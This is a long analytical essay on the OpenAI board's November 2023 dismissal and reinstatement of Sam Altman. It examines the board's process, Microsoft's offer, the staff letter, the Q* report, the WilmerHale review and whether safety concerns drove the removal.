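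The directors could also have put Altman on paid leave while lawyers investigated, which would have removed his authority over the witnesses and the records. The board could have told employees and Microsoft what the lawyers were examining and when they would report, and could have reinstated him without admitting a mistake. But Altman could have campaigned from home as he did after his dismissal, and the staff might have rebelled just as fast. He would also have kept his right to attend board meetings unless the four removed him as a director, which would have made the leave look like a dismissal. Leave was still probably the best option available, because the directors would have been asking people to wait a few weeks for an explanation, which is easier to accept than a final decision with no explanation.

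The directors could also have strengthened the board before removing Altman. The independents had failed for months to agree with him on new members, but Sutskever's change of side gave them four of the six votes, enough to elect new directors themselves, including someone with experience of removing a chief executive. Approaching candidates would have risked a leak, and electing them openly would have alerted Altman. The four could have reduced both risks by recruiting one or two people in confidence and announcing them together with the removal. They turned to outsiders only after the removal. On 18 November, with the company in crisis, they encouraged the addition of Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, who agreed to help both sides negotiate.

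Sutskever came to think that the process had been "rushed", and he blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". *Why Sam Altman was fired* summarises a similar judgement from Scott, who emailed Nadella and other Microsoft leaders on 19 November and described the board as ill-equipped to manage such a company. Scott's opinion deserves less weight because he worked for an investor that wanted the crisis over. Sutskever was criticising a process he had helped to drive, although he had renounced it long before he testified.

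Inexperience is only a partial explanation. Piedmont Exedra notes that McCauley had been on the board since November 2018, and D'Angelo ran a company of his own. The directors had also discussed the matter for weeks, but they seem to have rushed the planning for what would happen once Altman, his staff and his investors found out.

The directors defended their decision more than their method. In a statement on Sunday 19 November, they called the decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". McCauley later testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and said she had expected the stakes for AI safety to rise a great deal. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, said a board could not tolerate a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely claimed that the model didn't need one. He was assuming facts that Musk's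 lawyers had given him, and Murati's evidence contradicts one of them, that a review was missed.

McCauley's argument is a good one against giving Altman a warning, because the board would still have had to rely on his word. It is weaker against paid leave, since the directors would no longer have needed to trust him while they checked what he had told them.

### The statement of 17 November

OpenAI explained Altman's dismissal in two sentences of its announcement. The directors wrote that a "deliberative review process" had found that his lack of candour hindered the board's work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. In the rest of the text, they praised Murati, restated the nonprofit's mission and described the board. They wrote that Brockman would step down as chairman and keep his job. They did not mention that he had also lost his board seat, which readers could learn only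 from his absence from the list of directors.

The directors' process consisted mainly of private discussions and Sutskever's memos. Calling it a "deliberative review process" was generous, since the phrase suggests a structured investigation, perhaps with findings.

The announcement was short because OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said in public. This is conventional advice, since every further allegation gives a dismissed executive something to dispute in court, and examples can reveal who supplied them. But the directors had already accused Altman of misleading them, which is about as damaging as a dismissal notice gets, and without details nobody could assess the accusation. People guessed at the cause. Eric Newcomer, whose AI conference Altman had attended two days earlier, wrote that everyone wanted to know how much money OpenAI was really losing.

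The directors did not explain their decision any further in private. At a staff meeting at 2 p.m. that Friday, an employee asked whether they would ever find out what Altman had done, and Sutskever answered, "No." Executives then pressed the board for specific examples for about 40 minutes, according to *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman’s Wild Ouster From OpenAI*. The directors refused, citing legal reasons. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had no explanation from the board to pass on and told staff in a memo that there had been a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the directors.

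Protecting Murati cannot fully justify this silence. The directors knew firsthand that Altman had not told them about ChatGPT's release or, by their account, his ownership of the Startup Fund. They could have described both incidents without using anything from Murati or Sutskever. This might not have persuaded employees who admired Altman, but it would have given people specific incidents to argue about. Even in their longer statement that Sunday, the directors wrote only that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their supervision of the company.

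### Murati, then Shear

Murati's experience made her a sensible choice. She had been part of OpenAI's leadership for five years and already ran research, product and safety. The directors announced that they expected a "seamless transition" under her while they looked for a permanent successor. According to thezvi, they were counting on her support, yet when they asked her to take over, they did not tell her why they had dismissed Altman. They seem to have assumed from her complaints about his management that she would back his removal, without confirming it.

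Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and didn't realize that she was the person best placed to legitimize the decision, by telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed to it.

Toner's frustration is understandable, but the directors had helped create the problem. They stayed silent partly to avoid exposing Murati as a source, yet they hoped she would identify herself as one. That would have meant admitting to hostile colleagues that she had helped bring down a chief executive she had not wanted to lose. The directors did eventually explain themselves to her. Early on Monday 20 November, when she was already working for Altman's return, she texted him that they had "walked me through all the reasons".

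On 18 November, Murati told the board that she could not continue as interim chief executive. The directors were already looking for someone else in case their talks with Altman failed. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Alex Wang, who led the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned them down. On the evening of 19 November, with no agreement on who should join a new board, the directors told Murati that they had chosen Shear.

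Shear had argued publicly for developing AI slowly and safely, which suited the board's mission. But he came from outside the company and had no following among its employees. Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy". Shear, whom the directors had appointed, said he would begin an investigation into Altman's removal. The directors had not held such an inquiry before the vote.

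## Why the removal was reversed within five days

When the directors chose Shear on the evening of Sunday 19 November, nobody outside the board, including Microsoft and the other investors, had the legal power to overrule them. Sutskever changed sides the next day, but D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four board seats. They gave way on Tuesday because most of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave, and without them the company would have lost most of its value.

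### Altman, the investors and the share sale

Altman began gathering support within hours of his dismissal. The New Yorker investigation reports that he took advice at his San Francisco house from Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Lehane encouraged him to post on social media, and Chesky sent a journalist unfavourable information about the board. Altman insisted that every director who had supported his removal should resign. The directors had decided to say almost nothing, so his side met little public resistance.

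Some OpenAI employees acted before anyone had offered them anything. Brockman, Jakub Pachocki, by then OpenAI's head of research, and a handful of other researchers resigned on the Friday night. GeekWire, which read court documents from *Musk v. Altman*, quotes an email in which Scott told Microsoft colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. On Saturday night most of the staff, including Murati, publicly backed the two men, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*.

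The venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI, among them Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive Capital, had a financial reason to want Altman back. Vinod Khosla had said he was ready to fund a new company led by Altman and Brockman. But as Shontell (2023) pointed out in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, if the two men joined Microsoft, outside investors would get no share of their work, and the investors' stakes in OpenAI might become worthless. Thrive led the investors' efforts to bring Altman back, and by Monday afternoon Khosla was calling on Shear to quit.

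Investors were also considering legal action, and one of them said it could come "as soon as tomorrow", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They would probably have struggled in court because they had invested on terms that put the mission ahead of their returns, but a lawsuit could still have taken a lot of the directors' time and money.

Thrive could apply more effective pressure without threatening anyone. It was leading a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close at the beginning of December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so the offer gave employees a rare chance to sell them.

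### Microsoft's offer

Nadella texted Altman early on Saturday that he had "one idea". That evening he forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, saying the company had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Altman replied, "kk." Late on Sunday, after the directors had chosen Shear, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new research team.

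Hiring the whole staff would have been extremely expensive. Lightcap, who still worked for OpenAI, texted Altman and Nadella an estimate of the cost of paying employees for their equity. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, citing The Information, puts it at $25 billion without Sutskever's shares and $29 billion with them. This probably explains why GeekWire reports about $25 billion, while Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion. The lower figure averages about $32 million per employee, though senior staff surely held much more and most people less. It was nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI.

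Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said in a deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. Courthouse News reports that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or working for Google or xAI. This is plausible, since Microsoft's products relied on OpenAI's models and Microsoft stood to lose much of its investment if OpenAI collapsed.

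Whatever Nadella intended, his offer helped Altman. Nadella said publicly that he would back Altman at either company, so the directors could not count on their largest investor to help them keep the staff. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, giving Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Altman could also wait, because he had a good alternative. He later testified that he could have made a lot of money and had a "much easier life" at Microsoft, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

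### The staff letter

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed in full. They demanded that all the current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. They said they would otherwise leave "imminently" for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm, which she did not name, had helped to draft the letter.

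Early reports counted about 500 signatures. The number passed 700 later that day, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, and The Irish Times reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of Monday. Another common count is 745, and either figure is about 97 percent of the staff.

The directors did not give in at once. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told The Irish Times that they were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. The directors had some reason to do so, because although the employees wrote "imminently", they also wrote that they "may choose to resign", and signing did not commit them to anything.

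### Why the threat to leave worked

A board can control a company's money, contracts and property, but it cannot make anyone work there. At a company that owns mines or railways, much of the value remains if the staff leave. OpenAI depended heavily on people who knew how to build the next model, and Microsoft already had a broad licence to its existing technology. An OpenAI researcher wrote on X that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", The Guardian reported.

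If everyone who signed had left, the directors would have controlled a company of 23 people. Even if half the signatories were bluffing, more than 370 people, almost half the workforce, would have left. The directors might have rebuilt the company by hiring, but that would have taken time, and their brief talks about a merger with Anthropic ended without a deal.

A board need not give in just because its staff will probably leave. Suppose, using invented values, that keeping the staff without Altman is worth 1 to the mission, losing the staff is worth 0, and a settlement is worth 0.25 because it preserves some checks on him. If p is the probability of a mass departure, holding out is worth 1 − p on average, so the board should hold out as long as p is below 75 percent.

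Microsoft's offer made holding out less attractive in two ways. It raised p, the probability of departure, because employees now had somewhere to go together. It also made a departure worse for the mission, because the same people would continue the same work at a company that no nonprofit controlled. If the directors thought this was worse than simply losing OpenAI's staff and valued it at −0.5, holding out would be worth 1 − 1.5p, and they should now settle once p passed 50 percent.

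An employee who quit alone would have given up colleagues and possibly valuable shares, with little chance of changing the board's mind. Moving to Microsoft with everyone else would have been much easier, especially if Microsoft matched their pay and equity. Staying also became riskier as more people signed, because shares in an empty company would be worth very little. The rapid growth in signatures fits this explanation, though some people may not have seen the letter until later in the day.

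Other employers made it easier for staff to leave but did less to help them act together. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who joined his company. Mustafa Suleyman of the AI start-up Inflection also invited them to apply. If employees had scattered among several companies, OpenAI would still have been badly damaged, but Altman would not have had a ready-made team elsewhere.

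The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft had weaknesses. Nadella had announced only that "colleagues" would join Altman, and on 20 November Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had not commented on plans to hire the whole staff. The $25 billion was an estimate, and employees had no contracts entitling them to it. If Nadella had refused to hire anyone beyond Altman and Brockman, the others would have had to find jobs separately or wait for a new company to raise money. If Thrive had promised to complete the share sale regardless of who was chief executive, employees would have had less reason to fear Altman's absence.

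The directors couldn't control Microsoft or Thrive, but they could have given employees a convincing explanation. Some employees already distrusted Altman, and details of his alleged dishonesty might have persuaded them not to sign the staff letter. Waiting might also have exposed a bluff, since a threat to leave "imminently" becomes less convincing each day that people stay. But delay hurt the directors too, because OpenAI's customers were already approaching rival AI developers Anthropic and Cohere, and recruiters were pursuing its researchers.

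Fortune (2023) concluded that the threatened loss of staff ended the attempt to remove Altman, and that Nadella forced the board to back down by guaranteeing employees jobs. That is probably right, although employees were promising to resign before his announcement. Nadella mainly made their threat much easier to carry out.

### Why employees signed

The resignations on Friday night are the best evidence of loyalty to Altman. Pachocki and the others quit before Microsoft had announced its offer and before most colleagues had committed themselves. People who signed the letter on Monday took much less risk, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what they thought of him.

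Money clearly mattered to some of the employees who signed the letter. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the idea that the letter had been a cash grab. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article by a freelance journalist, quotes a former employee who had signed and called this "a blatant lie". "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included," the former employee wrote, recalling many conversations about how the crisis would affect the share sale. Although anonymous and plainly hostile to OpenAI's leadership, the source was describing their own finances and conversations they had taken part in.

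The same person said that many colleagues "didn't really trust Sam even back then" and signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. That fear is hard to separate from the financial motive, because OpenAI's collapse would have wiped out their shares as well as their jobs and work.

There is also some evidence that employees felt pressure to sign. A commenter on the article claimed to know "a bunch of people" who signed without fully supporting the letter because they felt overwhelming pressure, but guessed that they were a minority. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, an online discussion, a commenter with no inside information argued that anyone who refused would join a short list of people who disliked the boss. That would have been a serious worry by Monday night, when only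 about 23 names were missing, but it is a much weaker explanation for the first few hundred signatures.

Many employees were also angry about how the directors had acted. In the letter, they accused the board of undermining "our mission and company" by the way it had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman. An employee could agree with this accusation without having a view on whether Altman had lied, since the directors had refused to give examples.

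Murati and Sutskever both signed, although they had supplied much of the case against Altman. Murati later testified that Altman had been "creating chaos", so her signature can hardly have meant she had no complaints about him. According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction. He also said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing his equity, worth about $4 billion by Lightcap's figures. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed him to change his position over the weekend, so fear for the company may not have been his only reason.

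The directors would have needed a different concession to satisfy each of these groups. A guarantee of the share sale might have reassured people worried about money, and a fuller explanation might have calmed those who were angry about the process. Altman's closest supporters would probably have accepted only his return, but all the groups signed one letter and so made the same demand.

### Whether OpenAI's destruction could serve its mission

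After the removal, the directors met OpenAI's executive team. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that the executives said OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying with something to the effect that it would be consistent, though he thought she had put it even more directly. In their letter, the employees also complained about the remark, saying the directors held that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission".

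The remark is defensible as a statement about a nonprofit's duty. The directors owed their loyalty to the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and the commercial company was a means to that end. OpenAI's 2019 offer to merge rather than race rested on the same reasoning. If a charity's directors conclude that its business is harming the people the charity exists to help, they may have good reason to close the business, however valuable it is.

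It is much harder to argue that destroying OpenAI would have served the mission in November 2023. Most of the staff would have gone to Microsoft, whose chief executive had a duty to its shareholders, and continued developing frontier AI there. The nonprofit would have lost its influence over their work and most of the value of its assets. The directors would have needed to believe that the disruption would slow dangerous development, or that Microsoft would supervise Altman better than they could. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, but his answer at that point was "definitely 'No'".

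Toner's reply also made some sense as a negotiating position. If directors admit that they will do anything to save a company, anyone who can threaten its survival can control them. They weaken that threat by saying they could accept the company's collapse. But this tactic works badly when the people making the threat have other jobs to go to, and it is likely to alarm everyone whose livelihood depends on the company. The employees used her words as evidence that the board was unfit to oversee OpenAI.

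Toner's testimony in 2026 suggests that she did not treat the company's destruction as a goal. She said that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and the rest of the staff "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. This fits with her earlier remark, because she could believe that the mission might sometimes justify losing the company but did not justify handing the staff to Microsoft.

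### The terms of Altman's return

By Tuesday 21 November, the two sides were negotiating over who would join the new board. Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Scott used those words about Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a video game executive who had served on Amazon's board. He acknowledged in court that he had opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

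None of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety. He testified that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough "maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. He also said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his own suggestions. Taylor, who now chairs the OpenAI Foundation, testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors. Both men were formally right, but the directors needed an agreement that Altman would accept, and he was checking names with Microsoft first.

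Altman made concessions too. He proposed a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, although Smith warned him that Summers was "so mercurial" and would be deciding his future. Altman told the Microsoft executives that the arrangement was "bullshit" but that he wanted to save the company. The final agreement gave the employees most of what they had asked for:

| Demand in the staff letter | Result |
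|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor and Summers joined, with Taylor as chair |
| Altman and Brockman return | Both returned to the company, but neither regained his board seat |

Altman also agreed to an internal inquiry into his conduct. He returned as chief executive but initially had no vote on the board, which still included one of the directors who had dismissed him.

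## Whether the removal was about safety

When Altman came back, the public still did not know what the directors thought he had done, though he had agreed to an inquiry that might establish it. By then, the directors, OpenAI's managers and anonymous sources had given several accounts of whether safety had anything to do with his dismissal, and these accounts were not obviously consistent.

### The explanations of the first week

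In the announcement of 17 November, the directors gave Altman's lack of candour as their reason and made no accusation about safety. But at the end, OpenAI described the board's "fundamental governance responsibility" as advancing the mission and preserving the principles of its charter, a 2018 document that includes commitments on safety. A reader could connect the two passages, though the directors did not.

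At a staff meeting soon afterwards, Sutskever told employees that the directors had acted to ensure that OpenAI built AGI "that benefits all of humanity", according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work. Some employees took him to mean that OpenAI was developing the technology too fast. According to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*, Bloomberg cited an unnamed source who said that Altman and the board had disagreed about safety, commercialisation and the speed of development.

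Lightcap contradicted this on 18 November in a memo to staff, which Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed in full. He said "definitively" that the dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to any problem with OpenAI's finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He and other managers had talked to the directors several times by then, so he had some basis for the claim. But "definitively" was too strong, because he had not taken part in the decision and the directors had refused to give managers examples of what Altman had done. He was also denying any problem with OpenAI's practices, as customers and partners would have wanted to hear. He did not address the separate question of whether Altman had described those practices accurately to the board.

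The four directors told staff in a memo on 19 November that Altman had lost their trust and that the board could not do its job or advance the mission unless he left, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times report. They cited no specific incidents, about safety or anything else.

Shear asked about the board's reasoning before he accepted the job. At about 1 a.m. on 20 November he posted that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he would not have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reproduced the post.

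Shear's statement is the best evidence from that week against a safety dispute. He had heard the reasons from people who knew them, and he was on record as favouring a slowdown in AI development, so a safety motive would not have embarrassed him. But he also had a company full of angry employees to calm, which gave him a reason to play safety down. The phrase "specific disagreement" also leaves open the possibility that directors objected to receiving false information about a safety review, since they could do so without disagreeing with anyone about how safe the model was. However, "completely different" suggests that Shear did not have this in mind.

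A person familiar with the board's thinking described almost exactly this position to Axios within days of the dismissal (*What OpenAI's board was thinking*). The source said that neither a single incident nor a recent leap in AI capability had prompted the directors to act. They saw their main job as developing ever more capable technology safely, and felt they could not do it if they could not trust what Altman told them. The source was anonymous and defending a decision under heavy attack, but the early date shows that Toner and McCauley did not invent the argument in 2024 to improve their reputations.

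### The Q* report

Just after Altman's return, Reuters published a more dramatic explanation for his removal, carried by the Express Tribune as *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Two people told Reuters that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The story linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which had produced a model that could solve certain mathematical problems.

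The model could solve math problems only at the level of grade-school students. Researchers were excited because such problems have one right answer, while language models of the time answered by predicting likely words, which often produced different answers to the same question. They thought a model that could reliably find the right answer might be starting to reason, and might improve a great deal with more computing power.

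Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who supposedly wrote it did not respond to questions. One of the sources said OpenAI had acknowledged the project and the letter in an internal message. An OpenAI spokesperson said Murati had sent the message only to alert staff to certain media stories, without commenting on whether they were accurate. Even the sources who believed the letter was real called it one item in a longer list of the board's grievances.

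Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* soon reported the opposite, that the board had never received a letter about Q*. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger the same thing and said it was unclear whether anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). The sources on both sides were anonymous, so counting them does not help much. But the directors would know whether they had received a letter, and the sources who denied it seem to have been closer to the board.

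The timing also makes it very unlikely that Q* started the board's discussions about firing Altman. On 16 November, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had seen a major advance "just in the last couple weeks". If he meant Q*, the advance came around the beginning of November. By Toner's account, the directors were already talking seriously about firing him in late October, and Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year. As chief scientist, Sutskever presumably knew about Q* without needing a letter, and it may have added to his unease.

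### The WilmerHale review

Shear had planned to hire an independent investigator to produce "a full report", but a different inquiry took place. According to Platformer, the outgoing directors had obtained it as a concession during the negotiations. The new board was in charge of it, however, and a committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. D'Angelo, the only other director at the time, had voted for the removal and was not on the committee.

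After interviewing several law firms, the committee chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. Taylor announced the choice on 8 December 2023 in an update to his and Altman's messages to staff. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They examined management and governance problems that people had brought to the old board, and others that the lawyers identified themselves.

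OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, and some of them favoured the old board. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that their statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The directors expected the removal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. According to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor also told reporters that they had acted in good faith.

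Other findings by WilmerHale favoured Altman. The directors had acted on a shortened timetable. They had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given him an opportunity to address their concerns. His conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale attributed the removal to a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. It ruled out worries about "product safety or security" as the cause, and also ruled out how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, the state of its finances, and what it had told investors, customers and partners.

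WilmerHale's finding that the statement of 17 November was accurate confirmed that candour was the directors' real reason for removing Altman, but not that he had misled them. Its finding that his conduct did not mandate removal did not clear him either, because a board can properly dismiss a chief executive for much less than would oblige it to. It is reasonable to guess that the lawyers found no proven lies to the board, since these would arguably have obliged it to act, but that depends on what standard they applied, which OpenAI's summary does not include.

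McCauley testified that Altman's alleged misstatement about the GPT-4 Turbo safety review contributed to his removal. This is compatible with WilmerHale's conclusion that the removal did not arise from product safety concerns, if the directors treated the incident as evidence about Altman's honesty rather than about the model's danger. But another lawyer might have classed a false statement about a safety review as a product safety concern. The published summary does not describe how WilmerHale distinguished the two.

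Critics object that OpenAI released no written report. Outsiders can't check which of Altman's statements the lawyers examined, or whether they compared what he told the directors about GPT-4 with the deployment safety board's records. It is unclear whether a full report exists. OODAloop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one, but OpenAI mentioned only that they had briefed the committee several times. The missing detail matters more because Taylor and Summers, who were on the committee, had joined the board under the agreement that reinstated Altman. If they had found his dismissal justified, they would have had to reopen the crisis they had helped to end.

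Taylor and Summers defended the review in The Economist in 2024. They pointed to the number of interviews and documents, and wrote that both Toner and McCauley had provided "ample input". The review was more thorough than any inquiry the old board had carried out. Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep a law firm's work private, because witnesses may speak more freely and publication can waive legal privilege. Those are good reasons to withhold interview notes, but less convincing reasons to withhold even a list of which allegations the lawyers had found to be true.

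D'Angelo's position makes the outcome somewhat more credible. He had heard the original case against Altman, and he was still on the board when Taylor announced that it had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. He may have come to think that the allegations were weaker than he had believed, or he may still have believed them but thought that OpenAI would not survive a second attempt to remove Altman.

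### What the former directors said in 2024 and 2026

Toner and McCauley first set out their view at length in May 2024, in an article for The Economist. According to The Decoder, they wrote that Altman's long-standing behaviour had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". In 2023 the directors had referred only to their responsibilities and the mission, and had not mentioned safety procedures.

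Toner gave more detail that week on the podcast The TED AI Show. In an extract from the interview, posted to a forum as *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's "small number of formal safety processes". She said this had made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

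She also said the directors had taken years to act because Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation for any single incident. All four eventually concluded that they could not believe what he told them. This kind of reasoning can be sound if the incidents are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five independent incidents has a 60 percent chance of being innocent. The chance that all five are innocent is then about 8 percent. But the actual incidents may not have been independent, because a chief executive who was careless about keeping the board informed could have caused them all without meaning to deceive anyone.

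Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reports that Taylor responded to the podcast by saying he was disappointed that Toner was returning to these issues, and by citing the review's conclusion about safety. In The Economist, he and Summers wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of" AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. This went further than OpenAI's published summary, in which WilmerHale ruled out concerns about product safety but did not address whether the board could rely on Altman's reports about safety reviews. Taylor and Summers added that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". That is relevant first-hand evidence, but Altman had just returned from a dismissal for lack of candour, which gave him a strong reason to keep the new board well informed.

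In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, accused Taylor and Summers of attacking a straw man. He said they were rebutting a claim the former directors had not made, that an immediate safety concern had led to the dismissal. He was largely right. The former directors' complaint was about oversight rather than a dangerous product, although Toner and McCauley had brought up safety protocols, which entitled Taylor and Summers to address safety.

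In *Musk v. Altman*, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" and again put Altman's honesty first, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley linked her doubts about his word to her expectation that the stakes for AI safety would rise. The former directors have therefore been fairly consistent. They said from the start that they could not supervise Altman because they could not trust him, and later said more explicitly what they had been trying to supervise.

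Sutskever came closest to giving safety as a reason in its own right. According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he testified that he was concerned Altman's behaviour was not conducive to a safe environment for developing AI, and called the situation a "Hail Mary" (a desperate last attempt). Andrew Marantz, who wrote the New Yorker investigation with Ronan Farrow, recalled in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Sutskever did not think Altman was "the guy who should have his finger on the button".

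### The case that it was a breakdown of trust

Much of the complaint against Altman would have been serious at a company that made accounting software. Directors there would also object if the chief executive didn't tell them he owned an investment fund bearing the company's name, or misreported one director's opinion to another. They might dismiss him without considering public safety. Farrow told WNYC Studios that some of Altman's critics take roughly this view, and regard the problem as "just dysfunctional management", which even a board concerned only with profit could not accept at such an important company.

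The directors' behaviour during the crisis also fits this reading. They did not point to a model they wanted to stop or a safety measure Altman had refused to adopt. They chose Murati, who was already in charge of OpenAI's safety work, and then assured Shear that they supported selling the company's models. If they had believed OpenAI was about to release something dangerous, they would presumably have ordered a pause, or at least told the incoming chief executive.

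If this reading is correct, the directors would have dismissed Altman even if all his alleged misstatements had concerned money and personnel. That is quite possible, since Murati's criticism and most of the known passages of Sutskever's memo were about management. But some of the alleged misstatements did concern safety reviews, and McCauley said under oath that these influenced the decision.

### The case that candour was a safety matter

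OpenAI's board had the authority to stop the release of an unsafe model. To use it, the directors had to know which models the deployment safety board had reviewed and what it had decided. They relied mainly on Altman for this information. If his reports were unreliable, the directors could not tell which features had been approved, and they could not protect the public even if every product so far had been safe. An airline's directors would have similar grounds to dismiss a chief executive who misreported maintenance checks, whether or not they thought any aircraft was about to crash.

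This argument doesn't require Altman to have lied. If he was mistaken about the GPT-4 approvals, the directors were as badly informed as if he had misled them on purpose. His intentions matter much less for deciding whether the board could oversee safety through him than for judging his character.

The removal was about safety only if Altman gave the directors wrong information on points that could have changed a safety decision, and if this influenced their votes. The GPT-4 approvals are the clearest example of such information, though the public evidence about them is partly hearsay. McCauley's testimony is good evidence that the wrong information influenced her vote, and Toner's 2024 account suggests that it influenced hers. There is much less public evidence about D'Angelo's reasons.

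The argument also requires that the directors had no other way to get the information, and this part is weaker. Sutskever and Brockman both worked at OpenAI and sat on the board, and by autumn 2023 Murati was talking to the independent directors. The directors could also have told the deployment safety board to report to them directly. That would have fixed the problem of inaccurate reports about reviews, and if the chief executive had obstructed it, they would have had a much clearer reason to dismiss him. It would not have helped with the other matters where they had to rely on his word.

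OpenAI's mission is so broad that a director could call almost any dishonesty a threat to it, and "safety" would then mean little more than what the board ought to know. The best way to avoid this is to count only information on which a safety decision might depend. By that test, the GPT-4 approvals and the alleged statement about GPT-4 Turbo are safety matters. Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund is not, though it could still affect how much the directors believed him on other subjects.

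Some people at OpenAI took the broader view that a person in charge of such powerful technology needs exceptional integrity. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that some directors saw the memos as proof that a man whose role "entrusted him with the future of humanity" could not be trusted. Farrow told WNYC that in 2023 the industry had not settled whether to judge such executives by ordinary standards or higher ones. This argument does not depend on any particular safety review, but it assumes that someone who is not fully truthful in office politics will also be untruthful when the stakes are enormous. The allegations about Altman's office politics do not establish that assumption, though it may be true.

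The two readings conflict less than people have suggested in public. There is strong evidence that the directors did not dismiss Altman over a particular product, and fairly strong evidence that at least some of them cared about his candour partly because they were responsible for safety. It is much harder to establish how much that responsibility added to the ordinary reasons for dismissing someone they did not trust, and this probably differed among the four directors.

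### What Musk v. Altman settled

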